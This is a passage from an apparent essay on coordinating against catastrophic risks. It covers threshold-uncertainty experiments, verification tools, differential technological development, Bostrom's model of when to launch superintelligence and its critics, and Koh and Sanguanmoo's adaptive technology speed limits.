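Fear of a catastrophe can also hold an agreement together, as long as people know what would trigger the catastrophe. Barrett and Dannenberg (2012), in *Climate negotiations under scientific uncertainty*, tested this with 400 students at the University of Magdeburg in Germany. They divided the students into 40 groups of ten, and ten groups played each of four versions of a game.

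Each player could buy ten poker chips at €0.10 each and another ten at €1 each. Every chip that anyone bought earned €0.05 for each member of the group. If the group bought fewer than 150 chips, each member lost €15. Before buying, the players proposed a target for the group and pledged an amount of their own, but neither was binding.

In one version, the players knew both the threshold and the loss. In the others, they knew only a range for the loss (€10 to €20), the threshold (100 to 200 chips), or both. A computerised spinning wheel set the unknown numbers after everyone had paid.

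| What was uncertain | Average target proposed | Average total pledged | Average total bought | Groups sure to avoid the loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 152 | 147 | 151 | 8 of 10 |
| Size of the loss | 149 | 144 | 156 | 10 of 10 |
| Threshold | 166 | 158 | 77 | 0 of 10 |
| Both | 167 | 155 | 80 | 0 of 10 |

Uncertainty about how bad the catastrophe would be made no significant difference to contributions. Uncertainty about the threshold for catastrophe roughly halved them, even though players proposed and pledged more than when the threshold was known. Of the 20 groups that didn't know the threshold, 16 were certain to suffer the catastrophe and the other four had at least an 80% chance of it.

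Uncertainty about the threshold can weaken each player's incentive to pay. If the threshold is exactly 150 and everyone else has paid a fair share, a player who holds back five expensive chips saves €5 but loses €15. If the threshold may be anywhere from 100 to 200, an extra chip within that range lowers the chance of disaster by one percentage point. The chip is worth €0.15 plus the usual €0.05 to the player who buys it, far less than the €1 it costs, although it is worth €2 to the ten players together. Everyone would be better off if everyone paid, but each player does better by leaving it to the others.

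By the same calculation, a buyer recovers the cost of an expensive chip only if 15 divided by the width of the range, plus 0.05, is at least 1, so the science would have to narrow the range to about 15.8 chips or less. *On the Sensitivity of Collective Action to Uncertainty about Climate Tipping Points* (Barrett and Dannenberg, 2014) reports results for ranges wider and narrower than this, again with ten groups of ten for each version.

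| Threshold | Groups sure to avoid the loss | Players who bought at least what they pledged |
|---|---|---|
| Exactly 150 | 8 of 10 | 98% |
| 145 to 155 | 4 of 10 | 80% |
| 140 to 160 | 0 of 10 | 55% |
| 135 to 165 | 0 of 10 | 46% |
| 100 to 200 | 0 of 10 | 18% |

The six other groups with a threshold between 145 and 155 still had at least a 30% chance of avoiding the loss. When the range was 140 to 160, no group avoided it.

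Scientists reduce uncertainty gradually, often after countries have become used to doing too little. To reflect this, Hurlstone, White and Newell (2025), in *Threshold uncertainty, early warning signals and the prevention of dangerous climate change*, had groups of six play a ten-round game. Some groups at first knew only that the threshold was between $0 and $240, then unexpectedly received a narrower range before the sixth round.

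| Information about the threshold | Average total contributed | Average chance of avoiding catastrophe |
|---|---|---|
| Exactly $120 throughout | $119 | 90% |
| $0 to $240 throughout | $101 | 42% |
| Narrowed to between $84 and $156 | $109 | 38% |
| Narrowed to between $108 and $132 | $124 | 61% |

The more precise warning clearly raised contributions in the later rounds. But the improvement from 42% to 61% was not statistically significant, which is unsurprising with only ten groups of each kind. Only two of the ten groups that received the precise warning contributed the $132 needed to be completely safe, though this would have cost each player just $22 of the original $40.

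Research that locates a danger can therefore help people cooperate, even if it doesn't directly reduce the danger. But the experiments suggest that moderately better knowledge may not change behaviour at all. Barrett and Dannenberg doubt that climate scientists can ever locate the important thresholds precisely enough. An agreement to stop AI development just short of a dangerous level of capability would face the same problem, since nobody knows where that level is. The problem also applies to Hoel and de Zeeuw's hopeful result, because in their model every country knows exactly how much research is enough.

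Governments also dispute evidence for strategic reasons. *The Global Politics of Scientific Consensus* argues that states use negotiations over the reports of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the UN's climate science body, to strengthen their bargaining positions. The students in the spinning-wheel experiment could not do this.

The formula gives some reason for hope about the worst catastrophes, because the acceptable range grows in proportion to the loss. If the players stood to lose €150 instead of €15, cooperation could survive a range of about 158 chips, wider than any in the experiments. Governments facing human extinction might then cooperate despite a very uncertain threshold, provided they take the loss seriously and the cost of avoiding it is comparatively small. Even then, a country that expects the others to do nothing has little reason to act alone.

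### Tools that help people agree and check

The best-tested technology for coordination is monitoring from a distance. In 1972 the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to limit missile launchers, which each could count with its own satellites, so neither had to let inspectors in. Monitoring can also begin before a treaty takes effect. The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty is not in force, but in 2006 its monitoring stations detected North Korea's first nuclear test, which had a yield of less than a kiloton.

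Detecting a problem doesn't ensure that anyone acts on it. Satellites can now find individual leaks of methane, a powerful greenhouse gas, and the United Nations Environment Programme sends alerts to the governments and companies responsible. In October 2025 the programme reported that the share of alerts receiving a response had risen from 1% to 12% in a year, which still left almost nine in ten unanswered.

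Methods for verifying agreements on AI are mostly still proposals. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker et al., 2025) suggests combining security features inside chips, separate devices attached to chips, and human sources such as whistleblowers, so that one failure wouldn't ruin the whole system. The paper notes that engineers have yet to build many of the devices or test them properly against attacks. Rivals probably couldn't rely on an untested device to enforce a limit on AI, and developing it could take up much of the time the limit was meant to provide.

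Researchers have tested some AI tools for the other stages of reaching agreement, though never on an arms treaty. Michael Tessler and colleagues at Google DeepMind published one of the largest tests in *Science* in 2024. Their system read the opinions of a small group of British participants on a divisive question, drafted a statement the group might accept, and revised it after members criticized it. More than 5,700 people took part. Participants preferred the system's statements to those of human mediators 56% of the time, and the groups ended up less divided. This is good evidence that AI can help willing people write a common statement. But the participants did not represent anyone and gave up nothing by agreeing.

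In 2025 Michelle Vaccaro and colleagues ran a competition in which people wrote instructions for AI negotiators, which then held more than 180,000 negotiations with one another. Warm negotiators tended to get better results, while dominant ones were good at claiming a larger share for themselves. Diplomats might use such systems to look for bargains they had overlooked, but the competition tested only invented bargains that no parliament had to ratify.

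Better forecasts could help governments agree on how urgent a danger is. In October 2025 the Forecasting Research Institute reported that superforecasters still did better than the best language model on its ongoing test, but that on current trends the models would catch up around the end of 2026. Like the tournament discussed earlier, this test can't show who is better at estimating the chance of a catastrophe that has never happened. Rival governments might also distrust forecasts from each other's models.

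How much time these tools save depends on which part of the work is slow. If a treaty takes ten years, and drafting and technical analysis account for two of them, AI that does this work ten times faster cuts the total only to 8.2 years. The dispute over the annex to the WHO Pandemic Agreement is about who gets scarce vaccines, and faster drafting won't settle it. Verification tools may help more, because negotiators have often spent years arguing about inspections, and a reliable way to check compliance from outside can make some of that argument unnecessary.

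### When the prospect of a fix weakens other efforts

Critics of geoengineering have long feared that people will do less to cut emissions if they think technology can cool the planet. Economists call this moral hazard. It could apply to any promised fix, but the best experimental evidence comes from studies of climate change, and much of it does not support the fear.

In a German field experiment published in 2016, Christine Merk and colleagues told some of the more than 650 participants about spraying particles into the upper atmosphere, then gave everyone the chance to pay for cuts in carbon emissions. People who had learned about the spraying paid for more cuts, apparently because they saw it as a threat.

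Talbot Andrews and colleagues (2022) used a game in which "citizens" paid to prevent a simulated climate disaster and a "policymaker" could add geoengineering. Citizens kept contributing when the policymaker used it. But policymakers expected moral hazard, with citizens no longer contributing, so they avoided geoengineering even when it would have left everyone better off.

Evidence on removing carbon dioxide from the air is less encouraging. Victoria Campbell-Arvai and colleagues (2017) surveyed 984 American adults. Those who read about some removal technologies saw climate change as less threatening, which indirectly lowered their support for policies to cut emissions. Perhaps carbon removal sounds reassuring because it cleans up pollution, whereas spraying particles into the atmosphere sounds alarming. The promise of a vaccine would also sound reassuring, so the carbon-removal result may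 be a better guide to how people would react to it.

None of these experiments observed governments or fossil-fuel companies, which have more to gain from postponing expensive cuts. *Non-cooperative and cooperative climate policies with anticipated breakthrough technology* models countries as strategic actors that expect a breakthrough such as fusion energy. The countries free-ride on each other's emission cuts and research, so they pollute more and invest too little in the breakthrough. But the prospect of a fix can also increase effort. *Climate Treaties and Backstop Technologies*, a later paper by Barrett, examines expensive machines that capture carbon dioxide from the air. When countries prefer a cost-effective treaty that members have reason to keep, the availability of these machines substantially increases cooperation on ordinary emission cuts.

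Suppose institutions already remove 60% of a hazard, and a fix with an expected efficacy of 40% will arrive in year 20. Over a century, the fix lowers total risk unless anticipating it leads institutions to remove less than about 41% of the hazard. But if the fix has only a 20% chance of working instead of 50%, its expected efficacy is 16%, and a fall from 60% to 54% cancels the benefit. Overstating a fix's chances is therefore dangerous, because it encourages people to give up protection they already have for a smaller gain than they expect.

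### Differential technological development

Bostrom set out the principle of differential technological development in his 2002 paper on existential risks. He thought people probably couldn't stop the development of a feasible technology with large commercial potential, at least in a world of many independent states with limited surveillance. But they could still influence how fast each technology arrived and in what order, so he argued that they should try to slow down dangerous technologies and speed up beneficial ones, especially those that reduce the hazards posed by other technologies.

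For nanotechnology, differential technological development meant deploying defences before many independent powers had the means to attack. For biology, it meant promoting vaccines, drugs, protective equipment and sensors, while delaying biological weapons as long as possible. Bostrom's 2019 version of the principle also covers technologies that protect against natural risks.

In his 2023 essay *My techno-optimism*, Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, called for faster progress on technologies that make it easier to defend than to attack, including protection against disease, secure software and tools for judging whether information is true. He named this approach d/acc, where "acc" stands for acceleration and the "d" can stand for defensive, decentralised, democratic or differential. Buterin also feared that a central authority given enough power to prevent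 disasters would abuse it, so he favoured defences that people can use without anyone deciding who can be trusted, such as good ventilation, which protects everyone in a building.

In *Notes on Differential Technological Development*, Michael Nielsen (2024), a physicist who writes about how science works, is sympathetic to the general aim but doubts that people can reliably tell which technologies belong in which group. He has no such doubts about fire-resistant building materials or safer aircraft, only about the long-term bets on new technologies that the principle is meant to guide.

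Opinions about such bets have already changed a lot. In 2002 Bostrom listed superintelligent AI among the technologies especially worth promoting, because it could reduce the risks from nanotechnology. Nielsen suspects that few people would now count work on superintelligence as protective, and he wonders how much such judgments depend on which danger people are discussing at the time. Bostrom also assumed that superintelligence would help defenders more than attackers, which Nielsen doesn't find obvious.

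Many technologies can both protect people and harm them. Nuclear weapons that could survive a first strike are meant to deter an attack, but they can also destroy a country. A brain-computer interface, which connects a person's brain directly to a machine, might help people keep up with AI, but it might also give a company or a government influence over their thoughts. Even a vaccine can help an attacker who immunises their own side first, though Nielsen thinks vaccines are clearly protective on balance.

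Research meant to be useful can also create dangers by accident. *How to be a wise optimist about science and technology?* (Nielsen, 2024) mentions the mousepox virus, which scientists unintentionally made far more lethal. The Australian researchers were trying to develop a contraceptive vaccine to control mice, and nobody reviewing their proposal would have called it weapons research. The virus they made killed even some of the mice that had been vaccinated against mousepox.

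It also matters who decides. Bostrom considered discoveries that help attack and defence equally to be neutral, or advantageous if responsible countries made them, but most governments consider themselves responsible. He also included surveillance among the technologies that reduce risk because it makes rules easier to enforce, whereas Nielsen expects it to increase risk by default. More generally, Nielsen objects that treating technology as the solution to the problems it causes gives more power to the people who make it.

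He would keep the principle, but recommends regularly reassessing each line of work, with independent assessments from people of different backgrounds, and studying which past technologies had surprising effects. That seems right, though reassessment works best for technologies that people can still redirect. A published method may already be widely known by the time a reassessment shows that it is dangerous.

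Nielsen also explains why markets supply too little protection against catastrophes. He describes a "safety loop" that works well when a product's dangers are immediate and obvious and fall on its buyers. Sales of the Comet, the first commercial jet airliner, never really recovered after several early crashes, and other manufacturers quickly learned to build safer aircraft. The loop works badly when the harm is delayed, is hard to measure or falls on other people, as with most catastrophic risks. Nielsen therefore proposes "coceleration", or speeding up both new capabilities and safety, including safety that no company can profitably sell.

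### When changing the order requires agreement

A protective technology can arrive before a dangerous one because someone speeds it up or because everyone holds the dangerous one back, which requires far more coordination. Suppose tools for making pandemic viruses will become widely available in 2040, and a vaccine that ends the danger will arrive in 2045. If the risk of catastrophe is 1% a year in between, the total risk is 4.9%.

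A single rich country could close the gap by paying to have the vaccine ready in 2040. If the effort had a 50% chance of success, and otherwise changed nothing, the risk would fall to about 2.4%. Delaying the dangerous tools until 2045 would work just as well, but every country able to develop them would have to cooperate. If there were ten such countries, and each had an independent 90% chance of keeping to the agreement, there would be only a 35% chance that all of them did, and the risk would be about 3.2%.

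Developing protective technology first largely removes the trade-off between speed and coordination when one government or foundation can pay for it, the research doesn't also help attackers, and people can foresee the danger well enough to know what to build. Masks, ventilation and routine sewage monitoring probably meet these conditions. They divert only some money from treaty negotiations, and they can be ready before a treaty is. Someone still has to install and maintain them, but each country can do that on its own.

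Holding back a dangerous technology is easier when it depends on something scarce. Nielsen gives the example of ASML, a Dutch company with an effective monopoly on the machines that print the most advanced chips. From 2018 the United States pressed the Netherlands to restrict sales to China, which required only two allies to agree, not the whole world. In early 2024 Nielsen thought replicating the technology might take well over a decade. But Reuters reported in December 2025 that Chinese engineers had built a prototype, though it had not yet produced working chips. If that leads to working machines within a few years, the restriction will have delayed China for less time than he expected. The restriction has also given China a strong reason to stop depending on ASML.

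Partial bans can still be useful. Nielsen compares them to the locks on his house, which wouldn't stop a determined burglar but are still worth having. He argues that public opposition never stopped nuclear power altogether, but probably made some kinds of reactor so expensive that nobody built them. Like the bans in Sandberg's survey, partial bans work best against technologies that need large investments. They protect much less against a government so afraid of a rival that it accepts a risk others would refuse.

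Some dangers may have no adequate defence. Nielsen calls cheap, simple weapons like the home-made nuclear bomb that Bostrom imagined "recipes for ruin". He thinks some could be dominant, meaning that they would remain extremely hard to defend against no matter what other technologies existed. People would then have to agree not to develop the branch of science that leads to the recipe before anyone had proved that the recipe existed.

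Buterin acknowledged a similar limit in a January 2025 follow-up to his essay. He still preferred defensive technology, but he considered what to do if AI became dangerous too quickly for defences to keep up. He suggested making developers and users legally liable for harm. If that was not enough, he proposed creating the ability to cut the world's available computing power by 90–99% for a year or two. Large AI chips would stop working unless several international bodies approved their continued use every week. Engineers would have to build this control into the chips in advance, and rival governments would have to agree on who could use it.

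## What delay costs, for whom, and how to choose when efficacy is unknown

So far, we have judged the better choice to be the one with the lower total chance of catastrophe. But delaying a technology also delays its benefits. About 170,000 people die every day, mostly of disease and old age, and some of the technologies that could endanger humanity might also help people live much longer. People who agree on every probability can still want very different delays because they count different losses.

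### Counting everyone who could ever live

Bostrom (2003) begins *Astronomical Waste* by arguing that delaying space settlement loses possible lives, which seems to be a reason to hurry. The Virgo Supercluster, a large group of galaxies that includes our own, has about 10 trillion stars. If 10 billion people could live around each, more than 10 trillion possible lives would be lost for every second of delay in settling the supercluster.

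Bostrom concludes, however, that a utilitarian who wants to maximize total well-being should care far more about safety than speed. Galaxies last for billions of years, while human choices can realistically delay space settlement by only years or decades. One percent of a billion years is 10 million years, so he estimates that lowering existential risk by one percentage point would be worth a delay of over 10 million years.

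The same reasoning applies to shorter futures. If a good future would last V years, a delay of D years is worthwhile when it lowers existential risk by more than D / V. For someone who expects humanity to last another 10,000 years at best, lowering the risk by one percentage point is worth a delay of up to 100 years. If V is 100 years, the same reduction is worth a delay of up to one year.

### Counting only people now alive

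On a "person-affecting" view, people have obligations mainly to those who exist now or will exist whatever we do, so extinction is bad because of what it does to them, and the people who would never be born are not an additional loss. Bostrom noted in a 2003 paper that a utilitarian with this view would have to balance the risk of dying in a catastrophe against the risk of dying of old age before better technology arrived. His 2026 paper works out that balance for superintelligence, so it doesn't contradict the earlier one.

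In its simplest model, humanity either launches superintelligent AI immediately or never does. Without it, the average person has 40 years left. If the launch succeeds, medicine keeps everyone's death rate at that of a healthy 20-year-old, about 0.07% a year, which gives a life expectancy of around 1,400 years. If it fails, everyone dies at once. With a chance of failure x, launching raises life expectancy when

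(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40

which holds for any x below about 97%. If success added only 20 years of life, the limit would be 33%.

Bostrom then lets people wait while research makes the AI safer. Let m₀ be the yearly death rate before launch, m₁ the rate after a successful launch, and d the steady rate at which research lowers the chance of failure. His solution amounts to launching once that chance has fallen to

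p* = (m₀ − m₁) / (m₀ + d)

This is nearly the same as the earlier stopping rule, h / (h + d), except that an individual's death rate (2.5% a year for someone with 40 years left) replaces humanity's hazard rate of perhaps 0.1%.

Suppose two people agree that launching today has a 20% chance of causing extinction, that research lowers that risk by 10% a year, and that other dangers add 0.1% a year until launch. One wants humanity to survive, and the other wants people alive now to live as long as possible.

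| | Aims for humanity's survival | Aims for long lives for people now alive |
|---|---|---|
| Best wait | 30 years | Under 4 months |
| Risk from AI at launch | 1.0% | 19.4% |
| Total chance of extinction | 3.9% | 19.5% |
| Expected remaining life of a person now alive | 675 years | 1,120 years |

They could agree on every number in the table and that about 53% of the people now alive would die during the 30-year wait.

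The second person's impatience depends heavily on how much life a successful AI would add. If it raised life expectancy only from 40 to 60 years, p* would be 6.7%, and the best wait would be 11 years. An older person with ten years left should accept a risk of nearly 50%, while a younger person with 60 years left should wait almost four years for the risk to fall to 14%. Bostrom argues that the old, the sick and the poor generally have the most to gain from an early launch, so giving extra weight to the worst off shortens the best wait.

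Discounting the future lengthens the wait in this model. At a discount rate of 3% a year, p* falls to 15.7% and the wait rises to about two and a half years. Discounting makes the extra centuries worth much less, but the near-term years people could lose keep most of their value. The effect can reverse if life after the launch would be much better than life today, because impatient people then want that better life sooner.

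### Moving fast and pausing late

Safety research may not progress at a steady rate. Bostrom expects moderate progress before anyone can build superintelligence, and then very rapid progress for some weeks or months, because researchers can study the real system and use it in their work. He expects progress to stay fast for about a year after that, then slow as researchers run out of easier problems.

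The formula for p* shows why this favours a late pause. Suppose the finished system has a 15% chance of causing extinction. If research lowered the risk by only 10% a year, people who count only their own lifespans would launch immediately, because 15% is below their limit of 19.4%. But if research halved the risk every six months, their limit would be 1.7%, so they would wait. If the fast progress lasted a year, they would launch when it ended, at a risk of 3.75%.

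Bostrom sums up his advice as "swift to harbor, slow to berth". In many of his scenarios, the best pause lasts months or a few years. Speeding up the earlier stage can even be worthwhile, because the period of fast safety research then starts sooner.

He warns that his results don't by themselves support any policy, since nobody controls the timing and a badly run pause could backfire. People might conclude that an early pause was pointless and refuse a later one that they needed. A pause that exempted national security could move the work into secret military programmes. He finds it more attractive for the leading company to pause and use its lead to work on safety, because that pause would end when a competitor caught up. But he notes that the lead is currently only a few months.

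### What the person-affecting model leaves out

Bostrom deliberately excludes future generations and what he calls "arcane" considerations, such as digital minds, aliens and the possibility that we live in a simulation. He also models failure as death. He points out that some people might survive a misaligned AI, which would make a higher risk tolerable. But permanent oppression of the survivors could be worse than death, which would lower the tolerable risk.

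In *Full speed ahead!*, Haggstrom objects to what the analysis counts and to how people may use it. He cares about future generations, and he thinks most people care about much more than how long and how pleasantly they live. He expects they would find it absurd to accept even a 1% chance of an AI catastrophe in exchange for a 1,000-year life.

He offers no survey, but in the go/no-go model, someone who refuses any risk above 1% must value the much longer life only about 1% more than their present one, or care about something else that the catastrophe would destroy. The second explanation seems much more likely for a person with grandchildren. Bostrom thinks concern for relatives may roughly cancel out, because young people also want their parents and grandparents to live. But this argument covers only relatives who are already alive.

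Haggstrom also objects that Bostrom never mentions consent. Haggstrom would require at least a solid majority of the world's population to agree before anyone launched a superintelligent AI. This is a strong objection to a company launching one on its own authority, but it doesn't show how long a delay should be. People who would die during the delay could also object that they never consented to it. However, a majority could vote to end a delay for the benefit of those still alive, whereas extinction would be irreversible.

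His last complaint is that the paper allows a "motte-and-bailey" tactic, in which someone makes the bold claim that the world should hurry, then retreats under criticism to the modest claim that a person-affecting calculation favors hurrying. Bostrom openly restricts his analysis to that perspective, and the title refers to "existing people". But phrases like "swift to harbor" are much easier to repeat than the assumptions behind them, so the worry about how policymakers will use the paper seems fair.

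### What faster science is worth

Living people also lose when ordinary science slows down. In *The Returns to Science In the Presence of Technological Risks*, Clancy (2024) compares those losses with the danger that faster biology would bring engineered pandemics sooner. He wrote the report as a research fellow at Coefficient Giving (then Open Philanthropy), which had to decide whether to fund projects that make science more productive.

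Clancy estimates how much science raises incomes and improves health over the long run, and measures both on one scale of well-being. In his preferred model, an average dollar spent on science does about 70 times as much good as a dollar given to someone earning $50,000 a year. He also assumes that science will at some point cause a sudden rise in the yearly danger from engineered viruses. He calls the period after that rise the "time of perils". The phrase is used more broadly elsewhere, but here it covers only biological dangers. Faster science makes both the benefits and the dangers arrive sooner.

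If the new viruses could kill many people but not end civilization, the benefits outweigh the harm unless the extra deaths exceed about 0.15% of the population a year, or about 12 million people today. The World Health Organization estimated about 15 million excess deaths over the first two years of the COVID-19 pandemic, so the new viruses would have to cause more deaths per year than that pandemic did, and keep doing so every year.

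Clancy estimates the real danger from the 2022 forecasting tournament, in which about 170 superforecasters and specialists debated 59 questions. Both groups' forecasts imply extra deaths well below his threshold. But he calculates from their answers that the specialists expected about 20 times as many deaths a year as the superforecasters did, and a yearly extinction risk 140 times as high.

The extinction forecasts can reverse the result. In one version of the model, faster science does more harm than good if the specialists are right and the long-term future is worth more than 100 years of the world's present well-being. With the superforecasters' numbers, the future would have to be worth vastly more for faster science to be harmful on balance. Clancy leans towards the superforecasters, but the two groups' past accuracy can't show which is right, so a funder who values the distant future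 has to choose without much evidence.

Whether faster science helps also depends on what ends the danger, as it did in Trammell and Aschenbrenner's models. If AI removed the danger from engineered viruses by a fixed date, without help from the science being funded, speeding up biology would only add dangerous years.

The tournament's forecasts slightly support the view that the danger is temporary. The specialists' median estimate of the chance that an engineered pathogen would kill more than 1% of humanity was 1.2% by 2030, 8% by 2050 and 10.25% by 2100. Taken at face value, these figures imply a risk of about 0.36% a year from 2030 to 2050 and only 0.05% a year afterwards. The superforecasters' medians imply about 0.06% a year in the first period and 0.05% in the second. Whether to hurry depends on what would make the danger fall, which neither set of medians shows.

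### Whether progress also brings the end forward

Ord (2024), in *On the value of advancing progress*, argues that the value of having all progress sooner depends on whether the end of humanity also comes sooner, so it is not obviously good.

In *Shaping humanity's longterm trajectory*, Ord plots the quality of human life as a curve over time and treats the area under it as the total value of the future. Suppose, for example, that humanity has ten years left and the quality of life is 1 in the first year, 2 in the second, and so on up to 10, for a total of 55. If a burst of progress put everything a year ahead, the first year would have a quality of 2.

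- If an asteroid ends humanity on the same date as before, the ten years run from 2 to 11 and total 65, a gain of 10.
- If a technology ends humanity, and it also arrives a year sooner, only nine years remain. They run from 2 to 10 and total 54, a loss of 1.

In the second case, humanity has the same history minus its first year. This happens with a pure step risk that depends only on the level of technology. If progress makes the world safer, perhaps because richer societies buy more safety, it might postpone or prevent the end, and the gain could be much larger than 10.

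A discount rate can justify faster progress even when progress makes the end come earlier. If each year counts 3% less than the one before, the loss of 1 in the example becomes a gain of about 0.4, because the better years come early and the lost year comes last. Ord finds this troubling and calls it "robbing tomorrow to pay for today" in a passage included in the forum question *Responses to Toby Ord's 'critique' of progress studies?*.

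His argument shows that the usual case for progress is incomplete, not that progress is bad. He suggests learning more about how progress affects the chance of extinction, or turning to differential technological development.

### Splitting the effort

People who share a view of whose losses count may still not know whether a technical fix or an agreement will work. Trying both may then be better, but only if each further dollar or year spent on either achieves less than the last.

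Suppose a budget can go entirely to a vaccine programme, entirely to international controls, or half to each. Each route has an independent 50% chance of working. If it works and has the whole budget, it removes 60% of a cumulative hazard of 0.2. Spending everything on one route lowers the chance of catastrophe from 18.1% to 12.9%.

If half the budget produces three-quarters of the effect, each route removes 45% of the hazard when it works, and splitting the money lowers the total risk to 11.2%. If half the budget produces only half the effect, splitting leaves the total risk at 13.4%, which is worse than funding one route, even though splitting cuts the chance that neither route works from 50% to 25%. The total risk already accounts for the lower chance of complete failure, so that doesn't deserve extra weight.

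Diminishing returns are plausible for many kinds of research, since the first few teams usually take the most promising ideas. Institutions can be different, because half the money for an inspectorate might pay for offices and no inspections. In that case, it would be better to fund the inspectorate fully or not at all. A second fix can also bring its own step risk.

Uncertainty about timing is another reason for a mixture. Ord argues in *Broad Timelines* that nobody knows when AI will transform the world, and that this should affect how people plan their work as a group. If a danger might arrive in three years or in 30, some people can work on measures that would be ready in three years while others start on slower ones. One person would find it hard to do both well.

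### Learning before an irreversible step

Waiting may also show whether a technology is safe, which is valuable if people can still decide not to deploy it. Suppose a new technology would end a background hazard of 0.2% a year, but has a 10% chance of containing a hidden flaw that would cause a catastrophe as soon as it was deployed. Testers could spend five years looking for the flaw before anyone deploys it, with a 70% chance of finding the flaw if it exists. If they find it, nobody deploys the technology, and the background hazard continues for the rest of the century.

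The total risk with testing is 5.2%, about half the risk without it. Even an 11% chance of finding the flaw would justify the wait. But if the government deployed the technology whatever the tests showed, the risk would be 10.9%, slightly higher than without testing.

Bostrom makes the same point with a model in which the first superintelligent system has one of seven levels of risk, from 1% to 99%, all equally likely. The probability that a system fails a test equals its risk. The average risk is 50% at first, and a single test at the start would change that estimate to about 20% if the system passed and about 80% if it failed. The best plan in this model is therefore a rule for responding to results, because no fixed date can be right for both a system that passes and one that fails.

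A regulator has a harder problem when a company does the learning. Koh and Sanguanmoo (2026), in *Technology Speed Limits*, study it mathematically. They make these assumptions:

- The technology is either good or bad for society, and nobody knows which at first.
- The company can increase its use of the technology or hold it steady, but can never reduce it.
- People learn by doing, as they use more of the technology, and by waiting, as side effects take time to appear.
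- The company knows at least as much as the regulator, but gains more than society does if the technology is good, or suffers less if it is bad.
- The regulator doesn't know how the company will learn or exactly what it wants.

Because of the last assumption, Koh and Sanguanmoo judge each policy by society's worst-case outcome. Their first theorem is that an adaptive speed limit is best by this standard. The regulator sets the limit at the speed it would choose if it ran the company itself with only its own information, and revises the limit as it learns more.

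The limit stops a company from going too fast. If the company chooses to go slower than the limit, it has probably learned something worrying or wants to keep the option of stopping. Since the company is more eager than society, anything that makes it hold back is also a good reason for society to hold back. The regulator therefore benefits from the company's private knowledge without having to ask for it. Softer measures such as taxes can do much worse. Koh and Sanguanmoo's earlier paper, *Robust Technology Regulation* (2024), shows that without hard quotas the worst case may be arbitrarily bad.

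Their second theorem concerns whether a government would keep its own rule. If the technology has a finite number of possible levels, only the adaptive speed limit both has the best worst case and never gives the regulator a reason to switch to a clearly better policy. This matters because a company that expects a rule to change may hurry or stall to influence the next one.

Waiting also gives institutions time to adapt. Koh and Sanguanmoo extend the model so that a bad technology may become good over time, as people pass laws or develop protective tools. This change can be slower when the technology is already widely used. The best policy is still an adaptive speed limit, recalculated to account for this change. Gan takes a similar worst-case approach to the unknown productivity of safety research.

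The theorems don't establish how fast is too fast. The model has one company and a regulator who can enforce any limit, but a foreign rival that ignored the limit would raise the level of technology anyway. Koh and Sanguanmoo don't settle who should set the limits or how to monitor them.

They also judge, with hindsight, that the 2023 open letter calling for a pause on large AI experiments was premature, because people had learned a great deal from stronger systems, which had not caused significant harm. But by their own reasoning, caution can be right even when the technology turns out well. Whether a pause made sense in 2023 depends on what people knew then and how much they could have learned by waiting.

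### Starting before the need is clear

Knowing more before acting is less useful for work that takes a long time. Ord's 2014 essay *The timing of labour aimed at reducing existential risk* weighs one reason to work later against several to start early.

The reason to wait is "nearsightedness", meaning that people see distant dangers poorly. Early work may therefore address the wrong danger, or address the right one in the wrong way. Ord thinks it quite plausible that specific research done too early has less than a tenth of the value it would have later.

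Other work is more valuable early. Changing direction helps more the sooner it happens. Training people or making an organisation more efficient helps in every later year. An hour of recruiting others might produce a hundred hours of later work. Some projects also have what Ord calls serial depth: each stage has to wait for the one before, like the floors of a skyscraper, so adding people at the end doesn't help much. Of these reasons to start early, Ord is least sure how important serial depth is.

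Much of the capacity to coordinate fits the second group. A government can't train inspectors before it has decided what they will inspect, and it can't test an inspection system before it has inspectors. Money, political influence and trained people are also useful against more than one danger, so a mistaken forecast wastes less of them.

Waiting for certainty can increase risk. Suppose there is a 30% chance that a new danger will appear in 15 years, adding a hazard of 1% a year. Suitable institutions take 15 years to build and would remove 60% of that hazard. If the danger is real, clear warning signs will come in year 10. If governments wait for those signs, the institutions will be ready in year 25, ten years after the danger appears. Starting now avoids 0.3 × 10 × 0.6 × 0.01 = 0.018 of expected hazard, or 1.8 percentage points of risk, even though there is a 70% chance that nobody will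 need the institutions for this danger.

Ord advised spending the decade after 2014 mainly on direction, training and growth, with more research on specific risks in the decades after that. He relied on a survey in which the median expert gave AI an even chance of reaching roughly human level by 2040. If this happens much sooner, as the AI Futures Project forecasts, his reasoning now favours specific work on AI, which will have to rely on whatever general capacity already exists. His reasoning still favours building capacity for more distant dangers.

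How early to start depends on how long the work takes and how much warning people will get. Astronomers might find a large asteroid decades before impact, leaving time to build a spacecraft after the discovery. An engineered virus might give a few days' warning, which is enough to use an existing agency but not to create one.
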